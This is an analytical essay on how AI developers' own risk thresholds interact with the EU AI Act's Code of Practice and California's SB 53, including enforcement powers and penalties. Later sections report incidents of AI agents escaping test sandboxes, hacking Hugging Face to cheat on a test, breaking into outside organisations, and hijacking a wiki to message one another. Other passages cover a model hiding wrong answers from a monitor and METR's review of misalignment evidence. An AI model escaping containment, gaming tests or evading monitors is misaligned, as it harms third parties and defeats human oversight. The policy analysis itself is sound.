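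Since version 3.1 in April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has said that the company remains free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy does not require them. The Mythos releases are a good example of a company using that freedom, and they suggest that a company with no threshold for a danger is not necessarily ignoring it.

But a voluntary restriction is easier to drop. Anthropic could open Mythos to everyone next month without crossing or redefining any cyber threshold, and no such threshold would require it to explain the decision publicly. If OpenAI did the same with Astra's full abilities, its framework would require it to conclude that the remaining safeguards were still sufficient. OpenAI would be judging itself, so the practical difference may be modest, but it would have to make a claim that critics could dispute.

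### METR's review of the evidence on misalignment

Tests are even less conclusive about the danger that a model will act against its developer. Anthropic now makes its case in long reports that cover all its models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Others are that hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance that models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

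In October, three METR researchers examined that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own for the review, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR says it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

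Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026, but they disagreed with Anthropic about why. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That argument gets weaker with every new model, while one based on good safeguards might have continued to hold.

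Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the full version, because the public version alone would have given readers too favourable a picture.

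Other developers have the same problem as Anthropic. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of auditing and verifying companies' safety claims is premature while the claims are so loose. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI ran a test and got 78%, but would find it much harder to audit a judgement that a risk is "low".

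### Bans and safeguards

If the EU bans a use of AI, such as inferring office workers' emotions from their faces to judge their performance, a firm can't sell a tool for that use even if it adds security or monitoring. Under its own framework, however, a company whose model crosses the highest threshold usually has to add safeguards and may then release it. Astra reached the top level of OpenAI's scale, and the public could use a restricted version 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

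In this respect a developer threshold is closer to the EU's high-risk tier, where a product is legal if its provider meets the requirements. It can still lead to a ban, because the company's framework bars release if the company judges that no safeguards are good enough. OpenAI held back some of Astra's training on similar grounds. But these stops last only until the company decides that it is satisfied.

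The difference is justified. Article 5 bans particular uses and leaves the underlying technology alone, so a ban on reading workers' emotions does society little harm. But the people who repair software need the ability to find its flaws, and they need it before attackers get it. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed every task in OpenAI's tests of finding, analysing and patching flaws. If crossing the Critical threshold had meant a ban, hospitals and banks would have lost that help, and other developers would probably have built a similar model anyway.

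This reasoning is less persuasive for biological weapons. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as an attacker, but few people have a legitimate need for a model that can design a new pandemic virus from start to finish, and people can't be protected from a new virus as quickly as software can be patched. OpenAI's framework nevertheless treats the two dangers the same way. The company has begun to prepare for models that reach Critical in biology, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to identify the main threats and the safeguards it might need.

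## Laws that require developers to write their own thresholds

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra against thresholds it had written itself. No law required the company to have a framework when it published its first one in 2023. The EU and California now expect the largest developers to have one, but neither specifies how dangerous a model must be before it needs more safeguards. Developers set that threshold themselves, and then have legal duties based on what they wrote.

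### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, for showing compliance with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's FAQ. Under the Code's terms, even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

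Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories promise to do about systemic risk. They must assess four risks for every covered model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
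- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

This list overrides some of the companies' own choices, because only one of the three voluntary frameworks compared earlier, Google DeepMind's, has a threshold for all four. The Code does not list automated AI research separately, but it names self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes of loss of control.

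Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests many candidates, including major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power, but a company may conclude that its model does not pose them.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of danger to compare the model against. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, though the signatory may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

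Signatories must define a tier that their models have not reached, which stops them from running out of thresholds. The top cyber tier in the compliance document OpenAI published in May 2026 has almost the same wording as the Critical level that Astra reached in September. OpenAI therefore needs a higher tier if it offers Astra in the EU, unless its unpublished documents already contain one. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached so far, which gives regulators some warning.

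The company then decides what makes a risk acceptable and justifies that decision in its framework. The Code requires it to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, the two components of a risk threshold, but either estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

A signatory must leave a safety margin when it applies its criteria. Suppose a company's tier begins when 40% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, and 33% succeed in the company's study. If earlier studies underestimated models by about ten percentage points, the company should treat this model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for model abilities that improve after the test and for users who get around the safeguards.

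The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify how large it should be. OpenAI's example is its practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has. That is a sensible use of a margin, but OpenAI was already doing it voluntarily.

### The rule against proceeding

Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. If necessary, they must also restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it.

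This rule goes further than a duty to publish test results. It applies both before and after release, so a company can't keep training a model that it considers unacceptably dangerous, even if no customer has access. However, the company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if its leaders decide that it is, they may proceed without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

### What the AI Office receives

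The AI Office gets more information than the public does. Signatories must approve their framework internally at least two weeks before they release the model, and must give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of approving it.

The company must also give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin the company used and what would make its reasoning fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside input informed that decision. The report must include all relevant test results, along with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than the final scores.

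The company may not redact this report unless national security law requires it. The AI Office should therefore be able to find weaknesses like those METR saw only in the unpublished version of Anthropic's risk report, without needing a company's invitation.

A company can submit the report on the day of release, though, and the AI Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later. The company must still promptly provide an interim version, with its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

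Signatories must also let independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text, lists two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process. It can also skip the step if an early search for qualified evaluators found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

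### Who has signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers thresholds. The number of signatories overstates the chapter's reach, because many are small firms whose models are far from the frontier. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

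Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Euronews (2025) reported Meta's objection that the Code creates legal uncertainty and includes measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Code is more detailed than the Act, whose main article on systemic risk does not mention tiers or safety margins. But that article still binds Meta, which must show compliance another way. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either.

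### California's duty to publish and comply

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. Other required topics include outside assessment, protection against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

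The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. These internal-use summaries could reveal a danger well before customers get the model.

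Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 puts a figure on harm. As California's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

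- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be a serious crime such as murder if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a criminal closely directs a model during a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage, the attack probably falls outside the second category because a human was supervising the model. A campaign that manipulates millions of voters normally falls outside all three categories.

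Under California's SB 53, a material contribution to the harm is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this broader causal test with the bill that became New York's RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. But SB 53's definition gives no minimum probability, so a company still has to judge when a risk is large enough to be "material".

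California also requires less of the thresholds than the EU does. Developers must describe their approach to thresholds, but SB 53 does not require measurable tiers or a safety margin, and it does not forbid releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable. While the bill was in committee, the California State Assembly described amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The enacted section instead requires summaries of assessments and results, which may reveal this but give the developer more choice in how to present it.

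The words "comply with" give the California law much of its force because they turn a company's promise into a legal duty, but they also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training if a model doubles novices' success rate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

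### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI now has separate frameworks for its own policy and for legal compliance. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code.

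| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident |
| Models covered | No legal compute threshold | Models covered by California's law or the EU's systemic-risk category, which rely mainly on compute |
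| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Three tiers |
| Cyberattack | High and Critical | Three tiers |
| Loss of control | Research areas without thresholds; AI self-improvement tracked separately | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Manipulation | Excluded | Covered, but with no tiers defined |

The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage would be too small to count under the Preparedness Framework, but it would be fifty times the Frontier Governance Framework's $1 billion figure. The newer framework's figures closely follow California's, except that its casualty figure counts only deaths, while California's also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 100 would therefore meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. It could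 still count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which introduces its figures with "including".

The much lower standard for harm has mostly not led to much lower capability thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, the second and third tiers match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI added a first tier for weaker models, but for weapons, this tier includes models that give "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts. Its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters.

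An expert who needed only that much help might be able to kill 51 people with a chemical weapon. The published document does not show how OpenAI got from the legal definition of harm to its tiers. OpenAI could fairly reply that its thresholds describe abilities, and that the same ability might lead to fifty deaths or five thousand, depending on the attacker. That would not explain why the threshold designed for thousands of deaths is also right for fifty.

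The law has had a clearer effect on loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no threshold. OpenAI's second tier describes a model that performs complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Such a model could, for example, insert software flaws that expert reviewers would miss. Astra's ability to hide deliberately wrong answers from a monitor is relevant evidence, but one kind of test doesn't show that it can reliably evade detection across many kinds.

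The new document is weakest on manipulation. OpenAI names manipulation as a systemic risk but calls its approach exploratory and defines no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release addresses influence campaigns better than testing before release. The argument has some merit, because the harm depends on how many people a campaign reaches and who runs it, and a laboratory test can't determine either.

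But the Code does not let signatories replace tiers with other criteria for the four named risks, which include harmful manipulation. The fuller framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office might contain the missing tiers. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems to be doing less than it promised when it signed.

### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic called its compliance plan the Frontier Compliance Framework and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy.

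The compliance document covers more risks than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sets tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation among the risks the document covers. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic assesses its models' hacking abilities against the tiers in the compliance document, which it wrote because of the law.

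SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it writes to satisfy the law. For Anthropic, that is the compliance document, so breaking a promise in its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not breach this duty. Keeping two documents therefore gives outsiders less legal assurance that Anthropic will do what the policy promises. Anthropic could still break the law by making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, but failing to keep a promise does not by itself show that the promise was a false statement.

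Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their safety commitments later, but the law does this only for commitments in the document it covers. A company with a separate voluntary policy can use it to try out ambitious ideas without risking a fine if they fail. However, it can also put its boldest promises in that policy, where they are hardest to enforce.

### How much freedom the Code leaves

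The main argument for this arrangement is that developers know their models best. They see dangerous abilities first, and they can rewrite a test when models outgrow it. If a legislature had written OpenAI's biology tests into law, it would now be enforcing thresholds that newer models pass too easily for the results to reveal much. A law that requires developers to set their own thresholds can stay in force as those thresholds change.

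The arrangement also makes every covered company do work that only some did before. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published just after the Code, predicted that it would shift companies towards safer practices. Companies new to this work can start from METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based mainly on the Code and includes example wording that anyone may copy.

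The drawback of these laws is that the regulated company decides how strict the rule will be. Companies had the same freedom when they wrote their voluntary frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

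Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written, which may differ from what they do, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Low scores are unsurprising in a field much younger than aviation. But the Code leaves companies to define their own risk tolerance, so weakness in that area matters more than most.

The Code limits this freedom by requiring providers to consider all four risks and to set their criteria in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the advance requirement critical because it prevents providers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release decision. CSET also notes that providers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

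Suppose one company sets its biological tier at a model that raises a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and another sets it at 50 points. Both tiers are measurable, but if each company's model raises the chance by 20 points, only the first company has to treat its model as having reached the tier. The second must still justify its choice to the AI Office, which could object that 50 points is far too high, but the Code contains no figure that would settle the disagreement.

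Companies' actual tiers are harder to compare because they rarely use such numbers. OpenAI's second tier for weapons, for example, depends on "meaningful" help to a novice. The Code requires tiers to be measurable but does not define "measurable", so it is unclear whether OpenAI's wording meets the requirement.

The requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework could do more to raise standards. The Code defines best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as working best, and the state of the art as something beyond that. A company could therefore find it hard to defend a framework that lagged well behind its competitors'. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

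Copying competitors would help much less with the thresholds themselves. A company that did so would score 75% on risk governance, which includes internal audits and independent oversight, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance. If no company has a good answer to how much risk is acceptable, a standard based on what companies do can't provide one. The AI Office could start to fill that gap through its guidance on the AI Act, without a new law, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with that guidance.

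## Who checks compliance and what penalties apply

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities carry out most investigations of AI systems, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. In California, only the state's attorney general can sue. No outside body enforces a company's voluntary policy, so the company's staff, directors and invited reviewers have to check compliance.

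*CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, by Fine, gives the maximum penalties for AI systems and those under California's law. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) gives the maximum for general-purpose models.

| Breach | Who enforces | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using AI for a banned practice | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
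| Most other duties for AI systems, including high-risk ones | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| False, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million |
| A company's voluntary policy | The company itself | None |

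### Fines for each tier of AI system

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the fines for AI systems. The maximum is either a fixed sum or a percentage of annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A firm with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million for selling a tool that infers office workers' emotions, and up to €60 million for selling a recruitment tool without checking its training data for bias.

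The second kind of fine won't apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, when the duties for those systems start. Some countries will have few officials who can judge whether a provider's bias tests were adequate, but national authorities can ask the Commission's scientific panel for help under rules published on EUR-Lex.

*EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, says companies could be fined up to 7% of turnover after the Commission's inquiries into AI developers. That is the maximum for banned uses, and for general-purpose models it is 3%. A company that neglects the risks of a model capable of helping with a biological weapon therefore faces a smaller maximum fine than one that sells an illegal emotion detector. The difference makes some sense, because a ban tells a firm fairly clearly what it may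 not do, while the duties for models depend heavily on judgement. A developer that the Commission shut out of the EU market could also lose far more than 3% of its turnover.

### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It has five main tools:

- Under Article 90, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk.
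- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine the provider.

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Under European Commission (2025) rules, a formal alert needs the support of a simple majority of them. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission can act without waiting for the panel.

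Providers have to answer formal requests from the Commission. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores one, the Commission can issue another, and then fine the company if it still doesn't reply. A company can therefore be fined even if nobody shows that its model was unsafe. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and that its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

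### California's attorney general

Under SB 53, California can penalise a large frontier developer for failing to publish a required document, misreporting an incident, misrepresenting its risks or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million, although several violations could bring several penalties. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour, and the EU's maximum for the same company would be about 300 times as high. SB 53 therefore relies more on bad publicity than on the fine.

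Fine also points out that SB 53 provides for enforcement only against large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold has to report serious incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. The whistleblower protections apply to both groups. Employees can win legal fees and court orders, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymised yearly reports on whistleblowing.

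An early dispute shows how hard it can be to prove that a company broke its own framework. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI said this reading was wrong but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.

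OpenAI may well have always intended this reading. But a company that can explain an ambiguous promise when it releases a model has a large advantage over anyone trying to enforce the promise. A court could reject the explanation, but only if the attorney general sued, because the Midas Project can't sue under SB 53. The complaint would also be harder to make today, because OpenAI now uses its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law.

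### How companies check themselves

Anthropic has given some power over its voluntary policy to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The managers who want to release a model therefore aren't the only people with a say in who examines it, but the trust does not decide whether the model is safe enough.

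Staff are often the first to know that a company has broken its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its internal rules for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. The new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally is useful when an engineer notices a skipped test but does not know whether the policy required it.

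In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that these lapses posed little risk. One of its remedies was to extend the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. The reason is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but a company that missed a legal deadline could not extend it on its own.

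The EU's Code of Practice also reaches inside companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- oversight, for instance by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by the managers who run the risky work;
- support and monitoring, for instance by a chief risk officer;
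- assurance, for instance by internal auditors.

The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must describe the arrangement in its safety framework. If a safety team struggled to get computing time from the product team, that would be evidence that the company was breaking the Code. The Commission could act on that evidence, whereas under a purely voluntary policy a complaint would go no further than the company's board.

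Outside reviewers such as METR can embarrass a company, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed, but they cannot make it change anything. Reputational pressure protects the public best against failures that outsiders can see, but many failures happen in internal tests.

### The agents that left their test environments

Incidents in the summer of 2026 put the EU's new powers to their first test within weeks. In July OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models, including OpenAI's flagship Sol, used a zero-day in another company's software to get from a closed test environment to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test.

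By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

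In another incident that came to light later, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The incident dated from the spring, but OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson would not reveal when OpenAI had sent its report. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

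In another case, from May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed passwords, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise.

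Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. California's SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risks, and even an alarming break-in may fall far short of a catastrophe. The EU's reporting duty can therefore cover warning signs that SB 53 misses.

### From information requests to a possible investigation

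News reports give different accounts of the Commission's first requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) quotes a Commission announcement of 1 September. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were made in October.

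Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the first requests went out in the week of 26 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety. Virkkunen said some providers did not need the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The announcement of 1 September concerned the same round. The October date fits a later round of questions about the incidents.

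The August safety questions were general, covering protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of models after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In an interview reported on 12 October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic, and several Chinese companies had received binding requests.

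The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Its members then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain how they had since changed their risk assessments and security. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as already investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the article, the companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient.

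In November the Commission asked for more information, according to Uuk, about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had said two months earlier that Astra was harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, ordered a company to restrict a model or imposed a fine. That is not slow for European regulation, but OpenAI released Astra less than a month after first warning about it.

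### Whether the law covers testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Both incidents at the centre of the inquiry happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

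The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main pre-training run until the model is retired. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be checking whether the company had properly assessed and reduced its models' risks, rather than regulating the test itself. The Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks.

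Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it expressly includes risks that come from developing a model. That wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exception for real-world testing is weaker support. Although the agents ended up attacking real systems, the Act uses "real-world testing" to mean planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, not accidents.

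The Commission's case is strongest if the model that escaped was already on sale in the EU, since the exemption covers only work done before then. It is also fairly strong if the company later sells the model, because the company then has to show that it managed the risks of development. It is weakest for a model that the company only ever uses internally. If such a model hacked a European hospital during a test, the hospital would have to rely on computer crime and liability laws.

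Even if the Commission wins this argument, some of its remedies are poorly suited to internal tests, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects customers and an internal test has none. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem. After an escape, that would be much more useful than a recall.

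Pandit also proposed checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their promises under the Code of Practice, including the promise to reassess risks after a serious incident. The Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks covers development as well as release. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so a company could argue that the Code can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts. Only the Court of Justice can settle this question, and a company facing a large fine has a strong reason to take it there.

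### Forty people and sixty experts

Before the new powers began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan said the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The two figures may differ because of when and how each source counted.

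This is a small team, but perhaps not too small for the job. The Code's drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, which gives the unit between two and seven people per company. It has fewer people per model, since Epoch AI had already identified 33 models above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025, or about one for each member of the unit. If GovAI's forecast for the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person would have to cover between three and nine models.

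Many models will need less attention because they are old or closely related to others, but a single serious evaluation can take up many people. OpenAI's test of Astra against a real browser ran for 41 hours with the company's own experts watching, and it covered only one kind of danger. The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members advise the AI Office part-time alongside other jobs.

The Commission plans to strengthen the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announced a call for this in July 2026, and the new capacity should be operational by 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will help. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks the resources, expertise and political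 support to act immediately. The slow progress of the inquiries is consistent with that view, though it could equally reflect the uncertainty about the research exemption.

### Relying on what companies declare

In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined several researchers and members of the European Parliament in writing an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk summarises it, they complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. A company reports how much compute it used, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results show an acceptable risk. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these claims itself, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

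The Commission had already rejected similar criticism. In September, a spokesperson answered calls for new safeguards by saying the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security. In October, Virkkunen argued that the law provides for new dangers by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU argues that companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans.

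This answers anyone who thinks the Commission lacks powers, but it doesn't answer the letter well, because a threat of fines discourages false declarations only if companies expect the Commission to discover them. In the RubyGems case, the company didn't make the declaration the law required. Information requests can't fully solve this problem, because a company that has overlooked an escape will leave it out of its answers too.

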